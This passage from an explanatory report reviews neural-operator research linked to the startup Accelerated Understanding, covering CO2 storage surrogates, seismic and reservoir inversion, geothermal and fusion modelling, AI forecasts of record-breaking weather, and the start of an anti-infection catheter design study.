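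In *Real-time High-resolution CO2 Geological Storage Prediction using Nested Fourier Neural Operators* (2022), Wen, Li and colleagues, including Anandkumar, placed finer grids inside coarser ones to handle the two scales. Each simulated reservoir was 160 km square and 100 m thick, with one to four injection wells, and each well had its own set of four finer grids.

| Grid | Area covered | Cell size | Cells |
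|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reservoir | 160 × 160 km | 1,600 × 1,600 × 20 m | 50,000 |
| Around each well, level 1 | 16 × 16 km | 400 × 400 × 4 m | 40,000 |
| Level 2 | 8 × 8 km | 200 × 200 × 2 m | 80,000 |
| Level 3 | 4 × 4 km | 100 × 100 × 2 m | 80,000 |
| Level 4 | 0.8 × 0.8 km | 20 × 20 × 2 m | 80,000 |

A four-well reservoir needs about 1.2 million cells this way. The finest spacing everywhere would take 3.2 billion.

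Nine Fourier neural operators make the predictions, five for pressure and four for gas. The first predicts pressure across the whole reservoir over 30 years. Its output around each well goes to the level 1 networks, whose outputs go to level 2, and so on. This gives each finer network the conditions at the edge of its small region.

According to the paper's supplement, Wen and colleagues simulated 3,011 reservoirs with ECLIPSE, a commercial solver, and used 2,408 for training. Because most reservoirs had several wells, this gave 5,916 training examples for the finer grids. On reservoirs not used in training, the average error in gas saturation (the share of the pore space that gas fills) was 1.8 percentage points within the plume. The average pressure error was 0.5% of the highest pressure rise in the reservoir. The errors on the training set were only slightly lower, at 1.2 percentage points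 and 0.3%, so the networks had not just memorised their examples.

The networks were 400,000 times faster than ECLIPSE for one well and 700,000 times faster for four, with ECLIPSE running on 20 Intel processors and the networks on Nvidia A100 chips. These figures are for predicting only pressure or only gas. ECLIPSE always calculates both, and predicting both with the networks takes almost twice as long as predicting one.

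To show how the speed could be used, the researchers predicted the outcome of a four-well project for 1,000 versions of the rock. They estimated that the solver would take nearly two years and reported that the networks took 2.8 seconds. At their stated 0.085 seconds per four-well case, running the cases one after another would take 85 seconds. With either time, an engineer could get a range of likely plume sizes during a meeting.

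Errors build up as each network passes its predictions to the next. At first, they made the finest pressure predictions 13 times less accurate than when the same network received correct inputs. Wen and colleagues reduced that error by more than half by adding typical errors from the coarser network to the training inputs, so that the finer network learned to correct for them. Adding ordinary random noise did not help, because the real errors had a pattern.

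A model at the scale Accelerated Understanding reports could avoid the chain. With 3.2 billion cells, 24 moments and two quantities, a uniform fine grid has about 150 billion values, well under the reported five trillion. Producing the training data would be harder. The reported speed-up implies that ECLIPSE takes about 16 hours for a four-well case. If its running time grew in proportion to the number of cells, one simulation on the uniform grid would take about five years. The company would have to train mostly on smaller or coarser examples and rely on the flow equations for the rest.

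The networks are also valid only within the ranges they were trained on: depths of 800 to 4,500 metres, slopes of up to two degrees and up to 2 million tonnes of gas per well each year. The rock in the training data always came from the same kind of random generator, so a reservoir with a large fault across it would probably be a new type of problem for the networks, even if its depth and average permeability were familiar.

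### Working back to the rock

All of this assumes the rock's properties are known. In a real project, engineers have samples and readings from a few wells and indirect evidence from seismic waves, and they have to infer those properties between the wells. This is an inverse problem, and often more than one answer fits the data.

Different arrangements of rock can give the same seismic travel time. If a wave passes straight down through 500 metres of rock at 2,000 metres per second and then another 500 metres at 4,000, the trip takes 0.375 seconds. It takes the same time if the two layers are swapped, or if the whole kilometre is uniform rock with a wave speed of 2,667 metres per second. More receivers and reflected waves would rule out some of these possibilities, but they would not reveal every detail of a region far from any well.

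Engineers therefore look for a whole set of rock models that could be right. In Bayes' rule, with m for the rock and y for the measurements,

p(m | y) ∝ p(y | m) p(m)

The factor p(m) is how plausible a candidate rock m was before anyone took measurements, and p(y | m) is how well that rock accounts for the measurements y. Calculating p(y | m) requires a separate simulation of the flow through each candidate rock.

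Simulating 10,000 candidates one after another takes about 417 days if each run takes an hour, but under three hours if each takes a second. An hour per run and 10,000 runs are realistic figures for industrial reservoir simulation. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026) reports that one run takes hours to days on a computing cluster and that this kind of work needs 1,000 to 100,000 runs.

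The comparison leaves out the computing time needed for training. Training a surrogate on 3,000 solver runs, about as many as in the carbon dioxide study, would require 125 days of computing at an hour per run. With 12,000 training runs, the surrogate would take longer than the solver on the first project and save time only on later ones. A pretrained model that needed few or no new runs would avoid much of this computing time, which is a good commercial argument for the company's approach if its model works on unfamiliar reservoirs.

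Anandkumar and researchers at Stanford, Caltech and Imperial College London have tried the inverse problem. In *Function-Space Decoupled Diffusion for Forward and Inverse Modeling* (Ju, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they simulated 30 years of carbon dioxide injection and recorded the gas saturation at two wells 491 metres apart, which gave 128 measurements covering less than 1% of the region. They then generated 2 million random rock models and used a neural operator to predict the measurements for each. They kept about 26,000 of the models, and a model was more likely to be kept if its predictions matched the recorded measurements well.

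That count depends on how strict the rule is. A candidate whose typical mismatch equalled the assumed measurement noise had a 61% chance of being kept. The rule used the average mismatch over all the measurements, whereas the standard formula for independent errors adds the mismatches up and would have kept far fewer candidates. Still, the surviving candidates show how much uncertainty remains with data from two wells. The true rock had an average permeability of 223 millidarcys, and the measurements narrowed the possible range considerably but did not determine the detailed pattern.

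Two million simulations would take 228 years at an hour each, and even with a fast surrogate, most of the computation is spent on candidates that fail. Ju and colleagues therefore trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to turn random noise into plausible rock models in 500 steps. At each step, the neural operator predicts what the wells would have measured, and its derivatives indicate how to change the rock to bring the prediction closer to the actual measurements. Producing 1,024 rock models took about 512,000 evaluations, roughly a quarter of the original two million. The average permeabilities and their spread closely matched those of the 26,000 candidates that passed in the original search.

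A network that learned rock and gas together matched the survivors slightly better on those two statistics, but its rock had a grainy texture that the reference models lacked. An energy company could easily miss such a fault if it looked only at summary scores.

The researchers used the same neural operator to select the 26,000 reference models and to guide the diffusion model. The close match therefore shows that the faster search works, but the comparison would not reveal errors in the neural operator's physics, because they would affect both sets of results. The data were also synthetic and covered a symmetrical formation at only one moment in time.

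A second experiment in the paper tested predictions from incomplete maps of the rock. With the full map, an ordinary neural operator predicted the gas with an error of 4.4%. When the researchers blanked out a random three quarters of the map and filled the gaps with zeros, the error rose to 86.9%. The diffusion model filled the gaps with plausible rock instead, and its error was 7.7%. This elevenfold improvement overstates the new method's advantage, because zeros are a poor way to fill a map. Still, real geological data are nearly always incomplete, so the ordinary operator's failure is a useful warning.

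### Seismic inversion on real and unfamiliar geology

Seismic surveys cover much more ground than wells. A source such as a vibrating truck sends waves into the earth and receivers record what comes back. In the simplest case the waves obey

∂²p/∂t² = v² ∇²p + s

where p is the pressure disturbance, s is the source and v is the wave speed, which differs from rock to rock. In full-waveform inversion, geophysicists guess v everywhere, simulate the recordings, compare them with the real ones and adjust the guess.

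The adjustment can go wrong if the first guess is poor. A 5 Hz wave repeats every 0.2 seconds, so if the simulated wave is off by more than 0.1 seconds, the nearest peak is the wrong one and the search moves towards the wrong model of the rock. Over ten kilometres at 3 km per second, a speed error of about 3% is enough to cause this.

*Ambient Noise Full Waveform Inversion with Neural Operators* (2025) is a rare test on real measurements. It uses the faint vibrations always present in the ground, recorded by lines of sensors across the northern Los Angeles basins. The researchers trained a neural operator on random patterns of wave speed, then used it in place of the solver. The inversion ran about 100 times faster than a conventional method. Part of the speedup came from using the network's derivatives instead of the second simulation that geophysicists normally run to work out how to adjust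 the rock model. The resulting maps agreed with several earlier studies.

The network had never trained on realistic geology, so its agreement with earlier maps is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use one model in many places. But the researchers offer the network for other regions only where the wave speeds fall within the training distribution. The agreement is also weaker evidence than a well drilled through the structure, since the older methods could share some of the network's errors.

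Other groups have had more trouble with unfamiliar rock. In *Physics-informed waveform inversion using pretrained wavefield neural operators* (2025), the network did not reach very low errors on any of the unseen velocity models, and some of its predictions violated the wave equation. Adding the equation as a constraint during the inversion helped somewhat. The researchers argue that a surrogate can be wrong about some rock models along the way as long as the final one is reasonably accurate. That is fair for the early guesses, but near the end the network has to distinguish the true rock from close alternatives, and a small error in its predicted waves can make the wrong one fit better.

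A single neural operator works poorly where the scale of the structures and the frequency of the waves vary greatly, so *SA-EMO* (2025) proposes a mixture of them. *Learning Generalizable Neural Operators for Inverse Problems* (2025) instead trains a network to infer the underground structure directly from two-dimensional seismic data, without a search. The network returns a distribution of plausible structures, which is useful because more than one structure can fit the same recordings. The seismic test kept the sources and receivers in the same positions, but an exploration company would need a model that works when their positions change from site to site.

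### Geothermal energy and critical minerals

These results bear most directly on geothermal exploration, where the company would have to infer the location of hot, permeable rock from sparse data and then predict how water moves through it. In *Scaling Physics Intelligence for the Earth’s Subsurface*, Gege Wen (2026) recalls that exploratory wells succeeded about half the time on the engineering team where she once interned. At that rate, a company drills two wells on average for each success. If better predictions raised the rate to two thirds, it would save money by drilling only one and a half.

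Wen, who led the carbon dioxide study, co-founded and now runs the company EarthFlow AI and teaches at Imperial College London. Her group builds models that forecast the long-term performance of geothermal wells. A web application with the group's carbon dioxide models has about 200 users a month, but she says the work still needs to be scaled up for industry.

Geothermal companies already have alternatives to Accelerated Understanding's model. Zanskar used computer models to find a geothermal system in western Nevada that had no signs at the surface and no history of exploration. Axios' *Geothermal company makes big discovery using AI* (2025) reported the company's claim that this was the first commercially viable find of its kind in over 30 years. Fervo Energy is working with Nvidia and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to simulate an entire fracture network, so that operators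 can see whether injected water is collecting as much heat as possible. The simulation will use Fervo's production records, and PNNL (2026) expects other operators to adapt it to their own plants. Such records are hard for a newcomer to obtain, and Accelerated Understanding has announced no comparable partnership.

A universal model also has to deal with regional differences. Portland State University's *How do you bet millions on heat you cannot measure?* divides the United States into geologically similar zones and trains a separate model of underground temperature for each. A single national model has to fit regions as different as Nevada's desert and the foothills of the Appalachians, and so predicts neither precisely. Heat and water obey the same equations in both places, so Accelerated Understanding's model should transfer between them for the forward problem. But to fill in the rock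 between wells, it also needs information about what rock is likely there, which depends on the region.

Critical minerals are probably a less natural fit than geothermal energy, because most ore deposits formed long ago and are now static, while heat and water still move through a geothermal reservoir. Physics can help interpret surveys, for example by predicting how a buried deposit alters gravity at the surface, but the answers are again ambiguous because a small dense sphere and a larger, less dense one at the same depth can have exactly the same pull. Explorers therefore combine many kinds of evidence. Carnegie Mellon University's *Harnessing AI to Find Critical Minerals* describes a project that will analyse satellite images alongside geological and biological data. Much of that evidence has no known PDE linking it to the ore, so a model built for physics has less of an advantage.

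### Fusion

Fusion is prominent in Anandkumar's research, but the company has not named it as a market. The founders did not include it among the uses they gave at the launch, and the podcast summary does not list it in their energy plans. "Energy systems" could cover a fusion reactor, but nothing the company has said suggests that it is selling to fusion developers.

The best-known claim, from Latent Space's introduction to its interview with Anandkumar, is that a few thousand samples are enough to predict plasma disruptions a million times faster than traditional simulation. In her 2024 slides, Anandkumar gave a lower figure of about 100,000 times for a group of simulations that included fusion, material deformation and ultrasound.

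A plasma is a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. In a tokamak, the most common type of experimental fusion reactor, magnetic fields hold the plasma in a ring, and a large electric current through the plasma supplies part of the field. A disruption is a sudden loss of confinement. The plasma loses most of its heat to the walls within milliseconds, then the current collapses. The collapse puts large forces on the vessel and can accelerate some electrons to nearly the speed of light, and these electrons may burn into the wall. ITER, the large tokamak under construction in France, will carry up to 15 million amperes, so its operators need to predict disruptions early enough to prevent them or limit the damage.

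Latent Space does not name the study behind the million-fold figure. It matches the result in *Plasma Surrogate Modelling using Fourier Neural Operators* (2023), which Vignesh Gopakumar, Stanislas Pamela and colleagues, including Anandkumar, wrote about simulations and camera images of plasma. The simulations used magnetohydrodynamics, which treats the plasma as a fluid that conducts electricity. One of its equations describes the magnetic field B:

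∂B/∂t = ∇×(v×B) + (η/μ₀)∇²B

The first term on the right describes how plasma moving at velocity v drags the field along. The second has the same form as the heat equation, and the electrical resistivity η divided by the constant μ₀ sets how fast the field spreads out. The field in turn pushes on the plasma, so a solver has to calculate both together.

Gopakumar and colleagues trained their network on a simplified version of these equations, using data from the JOREK solver. The simulations followed blobs of plasma drifting outwards in a two-dimensional slice. The network took the first moments of a simulation and predicted the following ones in short stretches, using its own output as the next input. It ran about a million times faster than the solver, with a mean squared error of around 10⁻⁵ on scaled data, which means the typical error was about 0.3% of the data's scale.

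That is accurate, but drifting blobs are a much easier problem than a disruption, which involves the whole plasma in three dimensions. If Latent Space meant this study, the million-fold speed-up does not apply to disruptions. The researchers also trained networks on camera images from MAST, a British tokamak, to forecast how the visible plasma would change. That work is closer to a real reactor, although a camera does not show the temperatures and currents inside the plasma.

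A millionfold speed-up would cut a ten-hour simulation to 36 milliseconds, which starts to be fast enough for control. A controller also has to be reliable. Latent Space describes TorchLean, a framework from Anandkumar's research that lets programmers write a neural network inside the proof assistant Lean and prove limits on its behaviour. Such a proof could guarantee, for example, that a controller never sends a magnet a command outside a safe range, but not that the network's forecast of the plasma is right.

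*GyroSwin* (2025), by Fabian Paischer, Gianluca Galletti and colleagues, addresses turbulence, another obstacle to fusion, which lets heat leak out of the plasma. This turbulence depends on how fast the particles at each place are moving, which a fluid model averages out. The gyrokinetic equation therefore gives the number of particles at each position and velocity, with three dimensions for position and two for velocity. At 100 points per dimension, describing a single instant takes 10 billion values.

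Fusion researchers often save compute by using models that leave out some nonlinear effects. GyroSwin predicted heat flow better than widely used models of this type, with about a thousandth of the compute needed for the full simulation. Its speed-up is much smaller than the blob network's, but it works on a harder problem that is closer to what reactor designers need to know.

GyroSwin is also a transformer, the architecture that Accelerated Understanding abandoned. It reduces the computation attention needs by applying it within small windows of the five-dimensional grid. To simulate this kind of turbulence, the company's model would have to handle two dimensions of velocity as well as space and time.

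## Extreme weather

Accelerated Understanding has offered less detail on weather than on chips or energy. The founders said at the launch that their model could predict extreme weather, but the company has published no forecasts and has not named a weather agency as a customer.

Anandkumar's weather research helped to start Accelerated Understanding. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, Jensen Huang encouraged her to pursue the idea after a project she led at Nvidia matched the accuracy of conventional weather forecasts at much greater speed. FourCastNet, the weather model her team released in 2022, is separate from the company's physics model.

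Business Standard repeats the claim that weather agencies use Anandkumar's work, and the claim also appears in sources about FourCastNet. A biography on Constellation Research's *Anima Anandkumar* page says her first high-resolution weather model runs at weather agencies. Summify's *Why Transformers Hit a Wall the Moment Physics Shows Up*, an automatic summary of her Latent Space interview, says the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has adopted it. Anandkumar made a more modest claim in an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, saying that ECMWF was "hosting" her model and others so that people could study their charts. A centre can publish a model's charts without relying on it for official forecasts.

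ECMWF introduced its own operational AI system, AIFS, in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. The US agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with global models derived from Google DeepMind's GraphCast. Neither system is a version of FourCastNet. Smaller agencies may well run FourCastNet, since its code is public, but none is named in these reports.

### How a conventional forecast works

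A forecast starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations leave large gaps, so forecasters combine their measurements with the previous forecast for the same hour, a procedure known as data assimilation. Suppose the previous forecast gives a town 20 degrees, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 22, with a typical error of 2. If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each value by the inverse square of its error:

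(20/1² + 22/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 20.4 degrees

ECMWF does this for millions of values together, and a measurement in one place also corrects the estimate nearby.

A numerical solver then moves this state forward in time. ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, HRES, has a grid spacing of about 9 km and 137 vertical levels, and runs up to ten days ahead, according to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026). The grid has roughly 860 million cells. Many clouds are smaller than a cell, so the solver approximates their effects. Thompson (2026), in *Dmitrii Kochkov*, identifies this approximation as a source of errors and biases.

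The time steps also have to be short. In the simplest schemes, air must not cross more than one cell per step. A jet stream of 100 metres per second crosses a 9 km cell in 90 seconds, so a 15-day forecast would need 14,400 steps. ECMWF's method allows longer steps, but they still last only minutes.

Because the atmosphere is chaotic, small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is useless, usually after about two weeks. Forecasters therefore run the solver many times from slightly different starting states. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. If a hurricane makes landfall in Florida in 10 of 50 members, forecasters put the probability of landfall there at 20%.

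Fifty members are enough for common events but not for rare ones. If an event has probability p, the chance that none of M independent members contains it is

(1 − p)^M

If a storm has a 1% chance of hitting a city, the chance that no ensemble member shows it is about 60% with 50 members and 0.004% with 1,000. Anandkumar makes this argument for AI forecasts, which take little enough computing to run ensembles of 1,000 or even 10,000 members. Adding members reduces only the sampling error, so if a model makes every heatwave two degrees too cool, all 10,000 runs will have that error.

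### The record that AI models learn from

AI weather models mostly learn from ERA5, ECMWF's hourly reconstruction of the global atmosphere since 1979. *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an optimal combination of observations and the output of a numerical model. ECMWF produces it by applying data assimilation to past weather, a process called reanalysis. ERA5 depends heavily on the numerical model where there were few observations.

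An AI model trained on ERA5 is therefore only partly independent of numerical solvers. But ERA5 contains corrections from real measurements, which the training data for most chip surrogates lack. A network can learn from those corrections and become more accurate than the solver's forecasts.

The network also learns ERA5's errors, which are largest for extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, counted the cases in 2022 where the temperature at a grid point exceeded its 1979–2017 record. There were 622,799 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, the starting estimate for its forecasts. Only 317,268 cases, about half of ERA5's total, appeared in both, although many of the others fell on similar days or at neighbouring points. A model can therefore look better or worse depending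 on which dataset researchers treat as the truth.

### FourCastNet and FourCastNet 3

Each of FourCastNet's six-hour steps replaces many short steps of the solver. In the latest version, FourCastNet 3, the rule is

u_next = F(u, t, z)

Here u is the current state, t is the time and z is random noise. Running the network again with different noise gives another ensemble member. A 15-day forecast takes 60 passes. The starting state still comes from data assimilation, so the network replaces only the second stage of a conventional forecast.

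The 2022 version predicted 20 quantities on a grid of 720 × 1,440 points, about 30 km apart at the equator. Pathak and colleagues, including Anandkumar, reported that its accuracy was comparable to ECMWF's for up to three days and slightly lower for up to a week. One forecast followed Super Typhoon Mangkhut and three Atlantic hurricanes four days ahead. The network produced a week's forecast in under two seconds and used about 45,000 times less computer time than conventional models, partly because it predicted fewer values. Each step gave about 21 million values, while ECMWF's solver has some 40 times that many cells, each with several quantities.

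That first version treated the globe as a flat rectangle. On a quarter-degree grid, neighbouring points on the same latitude are 28 km apart at the equator but 5 km apart at 80 degrees north, so a wave of fixed length on the rectangle has very different physical lengths at different latitudes. An ordinary Fourier transform also joins the rectangle's top and bottom edges, making the North and South Poles neighbours. These distortions do little harm over a few days but build up as the network reuses its own output as input. Latent Space reports that the values in weather models on such a grid quickly grow without limit.

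FourCastNet 3 uses spherical harmonics, which are the natural waves on a sphere. One can write any temperature map as

u(θ, φ) = Σ u_lm Y_lm(θ, φ)

where θ and φ give the position, Y_lm is a wave and u_lm is its strength. A larger l means finer waves, and m distinguishes the different patterns with the same l. To apply a filter that works the same way everywhere on the globe, the network multiplies all waves with the same l by the same learned number. This is the spherical counterpart of the Fourier layer, and ECMWF's own solver uses the same waves. Because much of the weather is local, FourCastNet 3 has four blocks with small local filters for every block that works on the global waves.

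Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *FourCastNet 3*, trained the network on ERA5 data from 1980 to 2016. Training took about 90,000 processor-hours in three stages, most of them on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Anandkumar is one of the researchers, most of whom work at Nvidia. They give these running times for a single 15-day forecast:

| System | Grid | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 0.25° (28 km) | 60 seconds | One Nvidia H100 |
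| GenCast (Google DeepMind) | 0.25° (28 km) | 8 minutes | One Google TPU v5 |
| ECMWF ensemble member | 9 km | About 1 hour | 96 AMD processors |

FourCastNet 3 is about 60 times faster than ECMWF's solver in elapsed time. In total chip time, the ratio is 5,760, although an H100 is much more powerful than the solver's chips and the solver works on a finer grid. The difference between the two measures helps explain why Anandkumar describes forecasts as "tens of thousands of times faster" while the FourCastNet 3 paper gives 60. At a minute per member, a thousand-member ensemble would take ten minutes on 100 chips.

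To measure accuracy, Bonev and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score. For M members x_i and an observed value y, it is

(1/M) Σ |x_i − y| − (1/2M²) Σ |x_i − x_j|

A lower score is better. The first term is the members' average distance from the observed value. The second lowers the score as the members spread out, so of two ensembles with the same average distance, the more varied one scores better.

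For 2020, a year outside the training data, FourCastNet 3 beat ECMWF's ensemble and nearly matched GenCast, then the leading AI model. The researchers scored the forecasts against ERA5, which probably favors FourCastNet 3 slightly, since ECMWF's forecasts score worse against ERA5 than against ECMWF's own analysis.

The score also would not change if someone shuffled the members' values separately at each place, even though the resulting maps would be physically impossible. Bonev and colleagues therefore also trained the network to reproduce the right mix of long and short waves. Its maps remained sharp and stable for 60 days. That is useful for studying what kinds of weather a season might bring, but it doesn't mean anyone can forecast a particular storm two months ahead.

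FourCastNet 3 has several strong rivals. Wessel and colleagues tested operational versions of two Google DeepMind models, GenCast (as WeatherGen) and its successor FGN (as WeatherNext 2). In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced that WeatherNext could give an extra day of warning for cyclones and that the company was making the model open source. Nvidia also released three newer open-source weather models in January, as Reuters' *Nvidia unveils AI models for faster, cheaper weather forecasts* (2026) reported.

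### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Anandkumar has said that everyone was surprised by how well AI models forecast extreme weather. As her main example, she says AI models predicted Hurricane Lee's landfall in September 2023 three to four days earlier than numerical models did. She also says her team's forecasts for Hurricane Beryl in July 2024 were more accurate and less uncertain. She thinks this works because hurricanes, though rare, have clear physical signatures that a network can learn, such as differences in pressure and temperature. That is plausible, but two storms chosen afterwards are weak evidence, and other early results were less favorable. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) reports that FourCastNet had the largest errors of the four models tested on one event.

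Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The final version was published in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They collected every case over land in 2020 where ERA5 values went beyond the 1979–2017 record for that place and month: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. They compared HRES with the AI models GraphCast, Fuxi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, but did not test FourCastNet.

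Over the whole year, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made), and the gap was widest in the first few days. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data. The same pattern appeared in 2018. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

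Part of the gap may come from how the AI models were trained. Each gives a single forecast, and training usually minimises the squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. If there is an 80% chance of 34 degrees and a 20% chance of 42, the best forecast by that measure is 35.6. If the existing record is 40, a model trained this way would never predict a new record here, even though one occurs 20% of the time. HRES simulates one possible outcome, so it sometimes predicts 42.

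In October 2026, Zhang joined a follow-up study of this problem, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*. It covers forecasts for 2022 and replaces Fuxi with Microsoft's Aurora. For every 1,000 heat records that occurred, its error rates imply these results:

| Model | Records predicted | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
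| HRES | 1,521 | 531 | 990 | 469 |
| GraphCast | 599 | 301 | 298 | 699 |
| Aurora | 380 | 268 | 112 | 732 |
| Pangu-Weather | 366 | 184 | 182 | 816 |

The main comparison in the first study measured errors only when a record occurred, so it left out false alarms. HRES correctly predicts 263 more records than Aurora but raises 878 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing a record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, which seems likely for a deadly heatwave but less likely for an evacuation.

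Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms in a separate test, and HRES still did better than GraphCast. But Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained roughly the same amount of information about coming records, though Pangu-Weather contained somewhat less. The models differed mainly in how often they predicted a record, which statistical correction could partly fix.

Wessel and colleagues compared whole ensembles, which avoids the problem of averaging. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF's ensemble by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%. Across lead times, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

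A computationally light statistical correction to ECMWF's ensemble reduced that share to 9–16%, so physics-based forecasts can be just as good at including records among their possible outcomes. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, and its Brier score improved by only 14%.

The AI advantage was also smaller against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's improvement on station records was 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, and 50–52% of the records were still hotter than every member of the AI ensembles. When ERA5 was used as the truth, the ranking depended on the score and the time of day. The study covers only temperature in one year, but it is good evidence that the best AI ensembles are now at least competitive at forecasting record heat.

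A local record may also resemble events from other regions in the network's training data. A temperature of 42°C would be extraordinary in London but is common in other parts of the world. *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, from the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, attributes successful predictions of unprecedented events to learning from other regions. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar case, GraphCast's good forecast of Dubai's record rain in 2024. They also cite an experiment in which FourCastNet predicted tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such storms. An event with no close match anywhere is probably much harder to predict than a local record.

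### Tropical cyclones

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how well FourCastNet 3 forecasts extreme weather. It compared ensemble forecasts of 106 tropical cyclones from 2021 to 2023, scoring each ensemble by the probability density it gave to the storm's observed position. FourCastNet 3 scored better than ECMWF's ensemble for 58% of storms, and GenCast did so for 68%. GenCast scored better than FourCastNet 3 for 62%.

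These majorities reflect small differences. FourCastNet 3's average score corresponds to only about 10% more probability density at the true position than ECMWF's. FGN did much better in a separate test on 41 storms from 2025. It beat ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the storms and gave the true position about 2.5 times the density. FourCastNet 3 was not in that test, so these results do not show how the two models would compare on the same storms.

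Wind speed is a weaker point for AI forecasts. FGN and the operational GenCast both tended to underestimate the strongest winds at short and medium lead times, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed closer to the reference. FourCastNet 3 had a smaller average wind error than GenCast for about the first six days, but that comparison used ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds. A forecast that matched ERA5 perfectly could still underestimate the danger.

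### What a general physics model would have to add

Finer detail might give Accelerated Understanding's model an advantage in weather forecasting. Speed alone would not give it much of one, because weather agencies can already download FourCastNet 3 and produce a 15-day forecast in a minute on one chip. The strongest winds in a cyclone often lie in a ring only tens of kilometres wide, which a 28 km grid can barely represent. A global grid with 1 km spacing and 137 levels would have about 70 billion cells. At six quantities per cell, five trillion values would cover about 12 moments, or just under three days at six-hour intervals.

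Training data for a 1 km model is hard to find. ERA5's grid is about 31 km, and no global reanalysis comes close to 1 km. The company would have to rely on numerical simulations, regional records such as radar, and the governing equations. The equations for moving air are well known, but even at 1 km a model has to approximate how droplets form and turn into rain, so the equations cannot fully make up for the missing data.

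Physical equations could still help forecast record-breaking events, which past data don't cover. Zhang and colleagues suggest training networks to respect physical laws as one way to get past the soft ceiling, and Accelerated Understanding reportedly trains its model this way. Zhang and colleagues also suggest hybrids, which combine a solver with learned parts. Google's NeuralGCM is already a hybrid, with a solver for the large-scale flow and learned components for processes such as cloud formation. Thompson reports that NeuralGCM matches the best models up to 15 days ahead. Bonev and colleagues object that hybrids still need the solver's short time steps, so they require a lot of computation at high resolution. A neural operator that learned from the equations without needing those steps would be an improvement.

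The model would also need a starting state. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen both start from ECMWF's analysis, so they still depend on the conventional system, even though they outperform it. Other groups have begun to build AI models that forecast directly from observations. This resembles the inverse problems the company wants to solve in geology, because the model has to infer the state of the whole atmosphere from scattered measurements.

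Rainfall forecasting may be the best opportunity for a newcomer. Floods are among the most damaging extreme weather events, and FourCastNet 3 does not predict rainfall, although Bonev and colleagues plan to add it. Zhang and colleagues left rainfall out of their test because ERA5's rainfall data has large regional biases, so a company would have to check its forecasts against rain gauges and radar to show they are accurate.

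## Medical devices, aircraft and robots

Accelerated Understanding has not named medical devices as a market, but Anandkumar's main example of simulation replacing experiments is a urinary catheter, a tube that drains the bladder. Bacteria can swim up the tube against the flow and cause an infection. Doctors place more than 100 million of these catheters a year, and about an eighth of users in the United States develop one of these infections, according to Scientific American's *AI-Optimized Catheter Design Could Prevent Urinary Tract Infections without Drugs*.

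The catheter did not come from the company's model. Zhou, Wan and colleagues published it in *AI-aided geometric design of anti-infection catheters* in January 2024, more than two and a half years before the launch. Caltech describes the work as a collaboration between several of its laboratories in mechanical engineering, biology and chemical engineering. Anandkumar's group supplied the neural operator, and Jenik was not an author.

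### How bacteria swim upstream

*E. coli* swims in straight runs and occasionally tumbles into a new direction. Liquid in a tube moves fastest along the centre and hardly at all beside the wall. For a typical urinary catheter 4.4 mm wide, carrying a steady 1.5 litres of urine a day, *Oscillatory surface rheotaxis of swimming E. coli bacteria* gives a maximum shear rate of 2.9 per second, so near the wall the flow speeds up by 2.9 µm per second for every micrometre of distance from it. Two micrometres out, about the length of a cell, the urine moves at only 6 µm per second. Zhou and colleagues put the cells' swimming speed at 20 µm per second, so a cell that stays close to the wall can swim upstream.

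The flow also steers the cell. If q is the direction it faces, then

dq/dt = (½ω + √(2/τ) η) × q

Here ω is the vorticity, which measures how strongly the liquid rotates locally, τ is the average length of a run and η is random noise. A cell that has just reached the wall must be pointing towards it. The liquid moves faster farther from the wall, and this difference in speed rotates the cell until it faces upstream. At the shear rate above, a quarter turn takes about a second. Further rotation would turn the cell away from the wall and then downstream, but by then it has moved some distance upstream, and a few cells have runs long enough to take them very far.

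Zhou and colleagues first simulated a coating that keeps bacteria 3 µm from the wall, but it barely changed how far the top 1% of swimmers travelled. Triangular ridges on the wall worked much better, for two reasons. A cell that follows the wall up a ridge leaves the wall at the tip, and the slope directs the cell into the stream. The ridges also narrow the channel, so the liquid speeds up at the tips, and the stronger vorticity there turns the cell around.

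### Searching for the best ridge

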